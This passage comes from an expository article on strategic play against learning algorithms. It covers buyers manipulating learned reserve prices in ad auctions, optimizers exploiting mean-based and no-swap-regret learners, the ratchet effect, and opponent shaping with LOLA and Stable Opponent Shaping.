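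Drutsa had already found a rule that does this, with a loss that grows in proportion to log log *T*. This is the slowest growth possible, even against truthful buyers. The 2017 paper adds a rule that reaches this rate without ever lowering its price, so a buyer who refuses can at best delay a price increase.

Log log *T* grows very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 3.7 for 10,000 rounds and 4.9 for a billion. But these results treat the buyer's discounting as fixed. The constant that multiplies log log *T* can be large for a patient buyer, and the minimum loss of *H*/12 still applies.

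When a bidder has rivals, it can't work out exactly how a low bid will affect later prices. This undermines the proofs, which infer a buyer's value from what a fully informed buyer would do. Drutsa (2019), in *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders*, handles this by dealing with one bidder at a time. In each round, the seller sets a personal reserve price for one bidder and gives everyone else a reserve so high that they could never profit by paying it, even to get better prices later. For bidders with discount factors up to 0.9, a reserve of 10 is enough. The seller takes turns among the bidders and drops those who turn out to have lower values.

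This brings the loss back to log log *T*, but the seller gives up the competition within each auction that normally keeps the price up.

### Bidding against a learned reserve price

These results mostly assume that every ad space is worth the same to the buyer. Amin and colleagues also cover values that vary, using an algorithm that learns and earns revenue in separate phases. In practice, advertisers value some viewers much more than others, and a seller can set its reserve price from a large set of past bids. *Bid shading* usually means bidding less than an item is worth, but when the seller learns its reserve price from past bids, a bidder may do best by lowering some bids and raising others.

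*Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a bidder's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The seller chooses the reserve price *r* that maximizes *r* times the share of past bids that reach it. If the bidder bids truthfully, that share is 1 − *r*, and the best reserve is 0.5. The bidder can then buy nothing it values below 0.5.

Suppose the bidder instead bids 0.25/(1 − *x*) whenever its value *x* is below 0.5, and bids truthfully above that. It bids 0.25 for an ad space worth nothing to it, and 0.33 for one worth 0.25. The share of bids that reach a reserve *r* between 0.25 and 0.5 is then 0.25/*r*, so the seller expects 0.25 from every reserve in that range. If the seller chooses the lowest of these equally good reserves, as Nedelec and colleagues assume, the reserve drops from 0.5 to 0.25. The bidder overpays for some low-value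 ad spaces in exchange for a lower reserve on all the others.

The table shows how this changes the bidder's profit compared with truthful bidding. The rivals bid truthfully.

| Bidder's strategy | No rivals | One rival | Two rivals | Three rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve every bid | +100% | +13% | −37% | −63% |
| Raise low bids as described | +100% | +57% | +33% | +20% |
| Best strategy of this type, knowing the competition | +300% | +76% | +38% | +21% |

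Without rivals, a bidder does best by bidding close to zero every time, as in the posted-price model. With even one rival, bidding zero wins nothing. Once there are two rivals, halving every bid leaves the bidder worse off, because the lower reserve does not make up for the lost auctions. Raising the low bids works in every column, and the bidder can do it without knowing anything about the competition.

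The second strategy does not reduce the seller's revenue from this bidder below what truthful bidding would bring. The bidder's extra profit comes partly from buying ad spaces that would have gone unsold at a reserve of 0.5. But when every bidder uses such strategies, the seller loses the benefit of its learning. Nedelec and colleagues show that with similar bidders there is an equilibrium in which the seller and the bidders earn the same as in an auction with no reserve price. For two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the seller's average revenue per auction falls from 5/12 to 1/3, and each bidder's average profit doubles from 1/12 to 1/6.

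These strategies require the bidder to know how the seller turns bids into reserve prices. Nedelec and colleagues consider this a major drawback, although a bidder can learn the seller's method by experimenting.

Whether distorting bids pays off also depends on how long the seller spends learning. *Robust Stackelberg buyers in repeated auctions* (Calauzènes, Perchet and colleagues, 2019) splits the auctions into a learning stage and a later stage in which the seller uses the reserve price it has learned. Distorting bids costs the bidder money in the first stage and earns it money in the second. If the competition is the same in both stages and the first has no reserve price, the bidder gains by raising its low bids, as described above, until the learning stage reaches a certain length. Beyond that length, it does better to bid truthfully.

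Calauzènes and colleagues assume that the bidder has to use the same strategy in both stages, because real sellers keep updating their estimates from recent bids. If a bidder faked low values and then returned to truthful bidding, its reserve price would soon rise. Frequent retraining therefore doesn't stop the manipulation in this model, but the bidder has to keep bidding low, and bearing the cost, to keep its reserve price down.

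### Evidence from advertising markets

In a 2007 study, Edelman and Ostrovsky found that advertisers bid strategically in auctions for advertisements next to search results. Both Amin and colleagues and Mohri and Muñoz Medina cite the study, and Amin and colleagues say the strategic bidding reduced the seller's revenue. But the study examined how advertisers respond to the auction and to each other's bids. It doesn't establish that they bid low to train a seller's pricing algorithm.

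Lawsuits against Google provide more direct information about learned reserve prices. OpenX (2025), whose ad exchange competes with Google's, alleges in a complaint that Google introduced a program called Reserve Price Optimization in 2015. According to the complaint, the program used each advertiser's past bids to set a personal price floor that overrode the publisher's. The complaint quotes an internal document that describes the goal as a reserve "as close to the anticipated first price as possible", meaning close to the advertiser's own bid.

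The complaint also quotes an email in which a Google employee wrote that if the floor depends on the advertiser's bid, the bidder has "a strong incentive to bid LESS than he's willing to pay". Buyers in Amin and colleagues' model have the same incentive. The email gives the employee's reasoning but no measurement of what advertisers did.

OpenX also alleges that Project Poirot, a program in Google's bidding tool for large advertisers, ran experiments to find exchanges that departed from second-price rules, including some that adjusted their price floors. The tool then allegedly cut its bids to those exchanges by as much as 90%. OpenX says that Google designed the program to harm rival exchanges and adjusted its own exchange to avoid triggering it. If so, the threat of lower bids restrained a seller's pricing, although Google owned both the buyer's tool and the seller.

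The complaint quotes one finding about Poirot from an earlier court ruling against Google, that using the tool led advertisers to spend an average of 9% more on Google's exchange. The complaint's description of Reserve Price Optimization relies on internal documents and cites no court finding.

*Product Vision for Auction Floors* (Kooverjee, 2021), an internal Google planning document that became a trial exhibit, describes price floors as a way to counteract shading. By then Google was planning for *first-price auctions*, in which the winner pays its own bid and so has a reason to shade even in a single auction. Publishers worried that without floors, bidders would shade more and more over time, especially in auctions with few bidders. Google's experiments suggested that most publishers were setting their floors too high, probably because of this worry.

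Kooverjee proposed a model that would set floors automatically and update them as the market changed. It was difficult to test because buyers in Google's experiments took about nine days to react to new floors. A seller that judged a new floor by its first few days could mistake a temporary gain for a lasting one. According to the document, an ordinary A/B test, which compares two versions side by side, cannot capture the buyers' reaction, so Google used special "buyer-reaction experiments" instead.

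The nine-day delay shows that bids respond to changes in floors, but buyers may simply have been adjusting to the new prices. Kooverjee does not say how large the reaction was, or whether any buyers were trying to influence later floors.

### The ratchet effect

Employers face a similar problem when they set targets from past results. If a worker makes 120 parts in a month when the target is 100, the employer may raise the target to 120 or pay less for each part. A worker who expects this has a reason to hold back, giving up some pay now to keep the target low. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Here the employer is the learner and the worker is the optimizer. In pricing, the Monotone algorithm removes one source of the problem because the seller promises never to raise a price the buyer has accepted.

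In a laboratory experiment, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found that workers held back substantially when the labor market had no competition. Adding competition nearly eliminated the effect, whether market conditions favored the firms or the workers. Competition also reduces the gain from manipulation in the bidding models. In Nedelec and colleagues' example, the most a bidder can gain by manipulating its reserve price drops from 76% with one rival to 21% with three.

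Experimenters can tell when someone is holding back because they know how much each participant could profitably produce. An outsider looking at an advertising market sees only the bids, and a low bid may just mean that the advertiser doesn't value the space much. A convincing field test would compare advertisers whose own bids determine their later reserve prices with similar advertisers whose reserves depend only on other people's bids. If the first group bid less when both groups faced the same current reserve, that would be good evidence that they were trying to lower their later reserves. The Google documents do not report such a comparison.

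## Playing against a learner whose rule is known

The guarantee that protects a no-regret learner in matching pennies doesn't extend to general-sum games, such as the trade between an advertiser and a publisher. In these games, the optimizer's payoff can vary widely depending on which no-regret algorithm the learner uses. The results below mostly concern an optimizer that plays many rounds and doesn't discount later payoffs.

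### What any no-regret learner concedes

Deng and colleagues show that an optimizer can earn close to its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. To do this, the optimizer plays almost the same mixed strategy in every round and waits for the learner to settle on its best response.

In the game from the first section, where the optimizer chooses U or D and the learner chooses L or R, the Stackelberg value is 2.5. The optimizer plays U slightly less than half the time, so that L earns the learner less than R on average. A no-regret learner can't keep playing L, because the losses would add up to regret.

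However, a very small cost takes a long time to work. The table shows what the optimizer is guaranteed if the learner uses exponential weights and has the highest regret that Hartline's bound allows.

| How often the optimizer plays U | Learner's loss from each round of L | Optimizer's average over 10,000 rounds | Optimizer's average over 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.02 | at least 0.82 | at least 2.32 |
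| 45% | 0.10 | at least 2.12 | at least 2.42 |
| 40% | 0.20 | at least 2.23 | at least 2.38 |

The result can fail only if some mix of the learner's other actions always gives it at least as high a payoff as the action the optimizer wants. For example, if two of the learner's actions always give it the same payoff, it can keep choosing the one that is worse for the optimizer without incurring regret.

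### Misleading a learner that relies on totals

An adversary can gain much more against some no-regret learners, including *mean-based algorithms*, which almost always play an action whose total payoff so far is the highest or close to it. Formally, if an action's total is more than γ*T* behind another's, the algorithm plays it with probability at most γ, where *T* is the number of rounds and γ (here not a discount factor) shrinks toward zero as *T* grows. Exponential weights with its usual settings is mean-based, and so is follow the leader with random head starts. A developer who retrains a model on its whole history, weighting old and new records equally, would get similar behavior.

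Deng and colleagues built a game in which an optimizer can exploit this. Each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first, and 0.1 stands in for a small number that depends on γ.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimizer plays Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Optimizer plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. It can't get a positive average payoff by committing to a fixed mix of Top and Bottom. If it plays Bottom more than half of the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2 per round. If it plays Bottom between 9% and 50% of the time, the learner chooses Right, but the optimizer loses 2 on Top at least as often as it wins 2 on Bottom. If it plays Bottom even less, the learner chooses Left and the optimizer gets 0. The Stackelberg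 value is therefore 0.

Suppose they play 1,000 rounds and the learner follows the leader. The optimizer plays Top for the first 500 rounds. The learner plays Left and the optimizer earns nothing, but Middle's total falls to −500.

The optimizer then plays Bottom for the other 500 rounds. Middle is now the learner's best response in every round, but the learner doesn't play it because its total is so low that it takes all 500 rounds to catch up. Left loses its lead after 50 rounds, and the learner switches to Right, which has a total of zero.

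| After round | Left's total | Middle's total | Right's total | Learner's next action | Optimizer's earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (play ends) | 900 |

The optimizer averages 0.9 per round, and would average closer to 1 if the 0.1 in the table were smaller. A mean-based no-regret learner shifts between actions more gradually than follow the leader does, but Deng and colleagues prove that the optimizer still earns *T* minus a term that grows more slowly than *T*, in a game where its Stackelberg value is 0.

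The learner earned 50 from Left, lost it, and then earned nothing from Right, so it finished with zero. Playing Middle or Right throughout would also have earned it zero, so by the usual measure it did nothing wrong.

### A separate record for each action

The mistake shows up in the learner's *swap regret*, which is the total it could have gained by choosing, for each action it played, the best single replacement in all the rounds where it played that action. In the 550 rounds in which the learner played Left, no other action would have done better. In the 450 rounds in which it played Right, the optimizer always played Bottom, so Middle would have earned 450 more. The learner's swap regret is therefore 450, or 0.45 per round, even though its ordinary regret is zero.

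A no-swap-regret learner would soon have moved from Right to Middle, and the optimizer would then have lost 2 per round. Hartline explains that such a learner in effect starts a new record when it switches to a new action, so the 500 rounds of Top no longer count against Middle.

Deng and colleagues prove that no optimizer can average more than its Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner, apart from an amount that vanishes as play continues. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, the optimizer's moves average out to a mixed strategy. If the learner's action were clearly not a best response to that strategy, the learner would clearly gain by replacing it, so only a vanishing share of rounds can fall in such groups. In every other group, the optimizer does no better than if it had committed to that strategy and the learner had best-responded, which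 by definition earns the optimizer at most its Stackelberg value.

Any no-regret algorithm gives this protection to a learner with only two actions. The learner's only possible swaps are to play the first action throughout, to play the second throughout, or to exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two swaps. A no-regret algorithm keeps both of those gains from growing in proportion to *T*, so their sum can't grow that fast either. In the game with L and R, an optimizer therefore can't average more than 2.5 in the long run against any no-regret learner.

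Learners with more actions need a different algorithm. Hartline describes a method by Blum and Mansour that runs one copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each action. In every round, each copy proposes a mix of actions. The learner then looks for a mix that stays the same if it uses the mix to pick a copy at random and plays an action from that copy's proposal. Each copy's feedback from the round is weighted by the probability of its own action.

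This protection takes more rounds to achieve. With *k* actions, *n* rounds and payoffs that span a range *h*, the best bound Hartline gives for swap regret is 2*h*√(*k* ln *k* / *n*), which is √*k* times the bound for ordinary regret. A learner with 100 actions therefore needs 100 times as many rounds to get the same bound for swap regret as for ordinary regret.

An optimizer can manipulate even a learner with small swap regret. Hartline gives a game with a Stackelberg value of 0 in which the optimizer gains 1 whenever the learner makes a mistake that lowers its own payoff by only ε. If the learner's swap regret is *r* per round, the optimizer may gain up to *r*/ε per round. With ε = 0.01 and a swap regret of just 0.005 per round, that is up to 0.5 per round.

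The protection also depends on the kind of game. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, a 2026 paper, describes low swap regret as sufficient and, in a precise sense, necessary for this protection in standard repeated games. In games with budgets, the learner can guarantee low regret against an optimizer whose strategy stays fixed, but not against every opponent.

### Selling to a buyer that learns

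*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) first showed how costly mean-based learning can be. In its model, the buyer is the learner and the seller plans around the buyer's updates, the reverse of the previous section. The item's value to the buyer changes randomly from round to round, and the seller knows only how likely each value is. The buyer uses a no-regret algorithm to learn how much to bid at each value.

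To see how the seller benefits, suppose there are 1,200 rounds. The item is worth 0.25 to the buyer in half of them, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in the remaining quarter, for a total of 600 across all rounds. A seller that posts the same price in every round can earn at most 300.

Suppose the seller instead gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges 1 for the other 600. The buyer follows the leader and keeps a separate total for each value. For each value, it keeps buying until its losses cancel its gains from the free items.

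| Item's value | Rounds in each half | Buyer's gain while the item is free | Loss per purchase at a price of 1 | Purchases at a price of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 300 | 75 | 0.75 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 75 | 0.5 | 150 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 150 |

The seller earns 400, a third more than it would at the best fixed price, even though it gives away half of the items. The buyer pays more than the item's value in most of its later purchases.

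Braverman and colleagues prove that a more elaborate version earns the seller nearly the full 600. The seller offers the buyer several possible bids, each free at first and expensive later, and coordinates when each becomes expensive. The same auction works for any probabilities of the different values.

This scheme works only if the buyer is willing to bid more than the item is worth. In an ordinary first-price or second-price auction, such bids are never better than bidding the item's value, so a sensible buyer can rule them out in advance. The seller's best plan against a buyer who does so is a first-price auction with a reserve price that falls over time.

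Suppose the item is worth 1, and the reserve falls from 0.5 to 0.1 after 500 of 1,000 rounds. By then, a bid of 0.5 has earned the buyer 250 and a bid of 0.1 has earned nothing. The lower bid now earns 0.9 per round instead of 0.5, but it would need 625 rounds to catch up and only 500 remain, so the buyer keeps bidding 0.5 to the end. The lower reserve also lets the seller sell in rounds when the item is worth less to the buyer. For some distributions of values, this plan earns many times as much as the best fixed price, but only a tiny fraction of the full value.

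The buyer can protect itself with a different algorithm. Braverman and colleagues adapt existing no-regret methods so that the seller can do no better than posting the best fixed price in every round. Their algorithm resembles Blum and Mansour's. Hartline notes that in games like this one, where the learner has private information that changes, the learner needs a stronger version of low swap regret than the basic one.

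It isn't clear how many real bidders a seller could manipulate this way. Braverman and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, which found that the behavior of most bidders on Bing was consistent with no-regret learning. But a bidder can have low regret without being mean-based.

### When being predictable pays

An optimizer can gain from manipulating a learner without making the learner worse off. In the game with Left, Middle and Right, the learner earns zero whether the optimizer manipulates it or commits to its Stackelberg strategy. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-Based Algorithms*, confirm that a mean-based learner's regret per round in this game approaches zero as play continues. They argue that such learners are better described as predictable than as exploitable, and cite studies of price competition and other repeated games in which both sides benefit.

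This can happen in price competition. Hartline describes markets where every seller charges a low price in the only one-round equilibrium. If one seller commits to a high price, the others do best by charging a medium-high price, and all the sellers earn more at their customers' expense.

A learner with low regret can still be worse off for being predictable, depending on the game. The buyer in the free-then-expensive example ends up with 150. It would have ended up with 300 if the seller had posted a price of 0.25 in every round, which also maximizes the seller's revenue from a fixed price.

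A no-swap-regret algorithm isn't always the most profitable choice either. If both players use one in the game with U, D, L and R, they settle on U and L and earn 1 each. The row player would earn nearly 2.5 by committing to a mix of U and D instead. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) prove that in almost every game without a *pure equilibrium* (a pair of fixed actions from which neither player gains by deviating alone), at least one of two no-swap-regret players would earn substantially more by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. Zero-sum games are an important exception.

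Brown and colleagues also find games in which a player facing a no-swap-regret opponent can do better, and never does worse, by using an algorithm that guarantees only ordinary no regret. Low swap regret limits the optimizer's gains, but it doesn't maximize the learner's payoff.

### What the optimizer has to know

To earn its Stackelberg value, the optimizer needs to know the learner's payoffs so it can work out which mixed strategy will produce the response it wants. It doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner uses, as long as it is a no-regret algorithm.

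To earn more in the game with Left, Middle and Right, the optimizer must also know that the learner is mean-based and roughly when play will end. The same plan works whichever mean-based algorithm the learner uses. If the optimizer keeps playing Bottom after round 1,000, Middle takes the lead and the optimizer loses 2 per round. To repeat the trick, it would have to play Top for 4,500 rounds, losing 2 in each, before Left caught up with Right. Recovering these losses would take thousands more rounds.

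An optimizer that doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to experiment, for example by playing one mix until the learner settles on a response, then trying another. Against a mean-based learner, each experiment may have to last as long as all earlier rounds combined to outweigh them, in which case 20 experiments take over half a million rounds. Brown and colleagues construct games in which the number of rounds needed to find the Stackelberg strategy grows exponentially with the number of actions when the learner uses a particular mean-based algorithm. In the same games, the optimizer can find that strategy much faster against any no-swap-regret learner. No-swap-regret learners are the best at keeping the optimizer from earning more than its Stackelberg value, but in these games they also let it reach that value more easily.

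The optimizer can save time with a good simulator, a program that predicts the learner's next move from the history of play. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a large class of games, a sufficiently accurate simulator reduces the number of interactions needed from exponential to polynomial. A developer that publishes its learning code may therefore make the optimizer's task easier.

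An optimizer that relies on an estimate of the learner's payoffs also takes a risk, because the estimate may be wrong. Handina and colleagues prove that, in general, no strategy can guarantee the optimizer nearly its Stackelberg value when the estimate is accurate and also guarantee it no regret when the estimate is wrong.

### The best plan can be hard to compute

Even an optimizer that knows everything may be unable to find its best plan. Deng and colleagues describe planning as steering a point through space. The point's coordinates are the running totals of the learner's actions, and they determine what the learner plays next. Each move by the optimizer shifts the point. They left open how to find the best route.

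Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, show that unless P = NP, no method that runs in time polynomial in the number of rounds and the size of the game can come within a certain fixed loss per round of the best sequence of actions in every general-sum game. Most computer scientists consider P = NP very unlikely. The result holds even if the optimizer can randomize and knows the learner's exact rule, and it covers a wide range of mean-based learners. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman had earlier shown something similar for exponential weights.

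The proof expresses a well-known hard problem as a game. The problem is to select as many points in a network as possible without selecting two that are directly connected. In the game, the optimizer uses some rounds to activate a point and later collects a reward for it. If it activates two connected points, other actions that limit the optimizer's reward become attractive to the learner.

In zero-sum games, by contrast, planning is easy because an optimizer that best-responds to the learner's current mixed strategy in every round comes within the learner's regret bound of the best possible plan.

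The hardness result offers developers little reassurance. It applies to worst-case games, in which the number of actions grows with the number of rounds. It also concerns the difficulty of finding a nearly optimal plan, but an optimizer needs only a profitable one. The plan that earned 900 in the three-action game has two stages and takes a few lines of arithmetic to check.

### Several learners at once

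Many optimizers face more than one learner. For example, the owner of an online marketplace may set the rules for thousands of sellers that use pricing algorithms. The guarantees on both sides are weaker when there are several learners.

*Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that an optimizer facing more than one learner can no longer count on its Stackelberg value. In one example, two learners each earn 1 if they coordinate on either of two conventions, such as both driving on the left or both on the right. The optimizer earns 1 under the second convention and nothing under the first, and it has only one action, so it can't influence them. If the learners start with the first convention, neither has a reason to leave it, so the optimizer gets 0. Its Stackelberg value is 1, assuming the learners settle on the equilibrium it prefers. In another example, the learners cycle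 through three outcomes that give the optimizer an average of −1/3, while even the worst equilibrium would give it 0. For learners with no swap regret, D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee that allows for this kind of coordinated behavior.

The learners lose some protection too. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) calls a group of learners jointly non-manipulable if the optimizer can do no better in the long run by changing its strategy over time than by committing to one fixed mix. The paper shows that a group can lack this property even if every member has no swap regret. If the learners could share secret random numbers, they could act as a single learner and use the single-learner solution. But competing sellers may not trust one another, and regulators often restrict what they can share.

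Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the group without shared randomness. The learners have to adopt them together but don't need to know what the optimizer wants. In every round, the algorithms must compute a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and no efficient method is known for doing this in general. Collina and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient no-regret algorithms can jointly protect the learners in every game.

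## LOLA and steering an opponent's gradient updates

The learners in the previous section choose from a short list of actions and keep a total for each. The behavior of a neural network agent depends instead on thousands or billions of numbers, called its *parameters*. At each update, the training program computes the *gradient*, the direction of change that would raise the agent's payoff fastest, and moves the parameters slightly that way.

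An optimizer that knows such a learner's payoffs and parameters can calculate the learner's next update and how that update would change if the optimizer behaved differently. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA), by Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), turned this calculation into a training method. The paper introduced *opponent shaping*, which means choosing one's behavior to influence how another learner updates.

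### The LOLA rule

Suppose each agent has a single parameter, θ₁ for agent 1 and θ₂ for agent 2. Their payoffs, *V*₁ and *V*₂, depend on both parameters. Foerster and colleagues derive agent 1's update in four steps.

1. A *naive learner* improves its own payoff while treating the other players as fixed. If agent 1 learned this way, each update would add δ · ∂*V*₁/∂θ₁ to θ₁. Here δ is agent 1's learning rate, and ∂*V*₁/∂θ₁ is how fast *V*₁ rises as θ₁ rises.
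2. A LOLA agent imagines that agent 2 is about to make a naive update of its own, Δθ₂ = η · ∂*V*₂/∂θ₂. The *look-ahead rate* η is the learning rate that agent 1 attributes to agent 2. Agent 1 now tries to raise *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after the imagined update.
3. If Δθ₂ is small, a straight-line approximation (a first-order Taylor expansion) gives *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂*V*₁/∂θ₂.
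4. Agent 1 works out how this sum changes with θ₁. Both factors in the last product can depend on θ₁. Foerster and colleagues count only the effect through Δθ₂, because that is the part that steers agent 2, and drop the other.

The resulting update is

change in θ₁ = δ · ∂*V*₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂*V*₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²*V*₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the naive update, and the second is the steering term. Its factor ∂*V*₁/∂θ₂ measures how much agent 1 gains when θ₂ rises. The factor ∂²*V*₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ measures how much a rise in θ₁ strengthens agent 2's incentive to raise θ₂. If both are positive, agent 1 raises θ₁ further than the naive update would. The steering term is zero if agent 1 has nothing to gain from a change in θ₂ or can't affect agent 2's incentives. The term also shrinks as η shrinks, so a LOLA agent has little reason to steer an opponent it expects to barely move at each update.

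### A game with two numbers

Suppose agent 1 sets a number *x* and receives a payoff of *y* − *x*²/2, while agent 2 sets *y* and receives *xy* − *y*²/2. Agent 1's payoff rises with *y* and falls as *x* moves away from zero. Agent 2 does best by setting *y* equal to *x*.

If both are naive learners, agent 1 accounts only for how *x* reduces its payoff, so it lowers *x* to 0. Agent 2 follows, and both earn 0.

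If agent 1 uses LOLA, both factors in its steering term equal 1, so its gradient changes from −*x* to η − *x*. With a look-ahead rate of 1, *x* rises to 1, *y* follows, and both agents earn 0.5. Agent 1 has to accept a small loss first. If *x* and *y* start at 0 and both learning rates are 0.1, its payoff is negative after each of the first five updates, because raising *x* lowers its payoff immediately and *y* takes time to catch up.

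| Look-ahead rate | Final *x* and *y* | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff | Agent 2's payoff if it also loses *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.005 | −0.095 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | −1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The payoff of 0.5 is agent 1's Stackelberg value. If agent 1 commits to some *x*, agent 2 eventually matches it, so agent 1's payoff is *x* − *x*²/2, which is highest at *x* = 1. With a look-ahead rate of 0.1, agent 1 considers only the first tenth of agent 2's eventual response and gives up most of the possible gain. With a rate of 3, it counts on three times the response it will get and does worse than if it hadn't steered at all. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists this focus on immediate effects and the need to know the opponent's learning rule among LOLA's main limitations.

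The last column changes the game by subtracting *x* from agent 2's payoff. Agent 2 doesn't control *x*, so both agents' gradients and updates stay the same. But agent 2 now ends with a payoff of −0.5, whereas it would have earned 0 against a naive learner. It has no regret, because *y* = 1 is its best response to *x* = 1. Agent 2's payoff enters the LOLA rule only through its effect on agent 2's updates, so the same steering can help agent 2 in one game and harm it in another.

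### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues' best-known results come from the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two agents choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting always earns an agent 1 more in the current round, but both agents do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

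The game has an unlimited number of rounds, with a discount factor of 0.96. Each agent's policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents keep their policies fixed during a game and update them between games. Foerster and colleagues compare this to a fleet of self-driving cars whose developer periodically trains a new policy on the fleet's data and deploys it to the cars.

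The table shows average payoffs per round when the agents could calculate their gradients exactly.

| Agents | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Two naive learners almost always end up defecting, while two LOLA agents usually learn *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other agent's last move.

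The steering term accounts for the difference. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability *p* after agent 2 has cooperated and with probability *q* after agent 2 has defected. Agent 2 gains 1 immediately by defecting, but agent 1's cooperation in the next round is worth 2 to agent 2, or 1.92 after discounting. Agent 2 therefore earns more by cooperating if 1.92 × (*p* − *q*) is greater than 1, so *p* must exceed *q* by more than 52 percentage points. A naive agent 1 has no reason to give agent 2 this incentive, but a LOLA agent widens the gap because agent 2's next update will then move toward cooperation.

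The naive learner also benefits from being steered, since it gets −1.54 instead of −1.99. It would get −1.04 by switching to LOLA. So in this game, each agent has a reason to adopt LOLA whichever method the other uses.

Agents usually have to estimate gradients from sampled games. When they did, two LOLA agents averaged −1.17, and two naive learners still got −1.98. LOLA with exact gradients also had the highest average payoff in a tournament against four older learning methods.

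### Matching pennies and the Coin Game

In repeated matching pennies with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents settled on showing heads half of the time in 98.8% of cases, and pairs of naive learners never did. With estimated gradients, LOLA pairs did so in 93.2% of cases and naive pairs in 13.2%.

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, by Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), uses a simplified game in which agent 1 sets *x* and earns *xy*, while agent 2 sets *y* and earns −*xy*. Zero is the balanced choice for both. Naive learners circle that point and drift away from it. With a learning rate of 0.1, they get about 0.5% further away at every update.

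For LOLA agents, the steering term adds −η*x* to agent 1's gradient and −η*y* to agent 2's. With a look-ahead rate of 1, the agents get about 9% closer to zero at every update. Favoring one side may increase an agent's reward now, but it also gives the opponent a reason to move against that agent.

The Coin Game is a harder test because the agents' policies are neural networks. A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2 points. If both agents take every coin they can reach, each averages zero points.

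Naive learners picked up coins regardless of color, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own color. In these runs, however, each LOLA agent knew the other's exact parameters, which a real competitor would normally keep secret. When the agents had to estimate the parameters from each other's moves, the share fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% that ignoring color would produce.

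An estimate of the opponent's parameters can reproduce its behavior and still be wrong, since many settings of a neural network produce the same behavior. This adds errors to the predicted update. Keeping parameters secret therefore gives a learner some protection from this steering, though it also made cooperation less common in the Coin Game.

### When both agents push too hard

Letcher and colleagues found that LOLA can make both agents worse off. Their example is a tandem bicycle whose riders face opposite directions. One rider pedals with force *x* and the other with force *y*, where negative numbers mean pedaling backward. The riders earn 2*x* − (*x* + *y*)² and 2*y* − (*x* + *y*)². The first term rewards each rider for pedaling forward, and the second penalizes both when their forces don't cancel out.

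Two naive learners stop changing when *x* + *y* = 1. At these *fixed points*, both gradients are zero and the average payoff is 0. If both riders are LOLA agents, each still has a steering term of 4η there, so each pedals harder, assuming the other will respond by easing off. Letcher and colleagues call this behavior "arrogant".

They analyze a version of LOLA that restores the term Foerster and colleagues dropped. If the learning rate and the look-ahead rate are both α, two such agents can only settle where

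*x* + *y* = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α).

With α = 0.1, the sum is 4/3 and the average payoff is −4/9. A smaller α reduces the loss but also slows learning.

An older method called LookAhead avoids the problem by anticipating the opponent's update without trying to influence it. It preserves the fixed points but loses the benefits of steering, and two LookAhead agents mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Letcher and colleagues' solution, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), multiplies the steering term by a number *p* between 0 and 1, recalculated at every update, and adds the result to LookAhead. If steering would pull the agents against the LookAhead update, SOS lowers *p* until the combined update no longer opposes it. SOS also reduces *p* toward zero when the agents' gradients become small, so that steering fades near a fixed point.

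Letcher and colleagues prove that with a small enough learning rate, SOS agents that start close enough to a stable fixed point converge to it. In experiments, SOS did about as well as LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma and averaged 0 in the tandem game.

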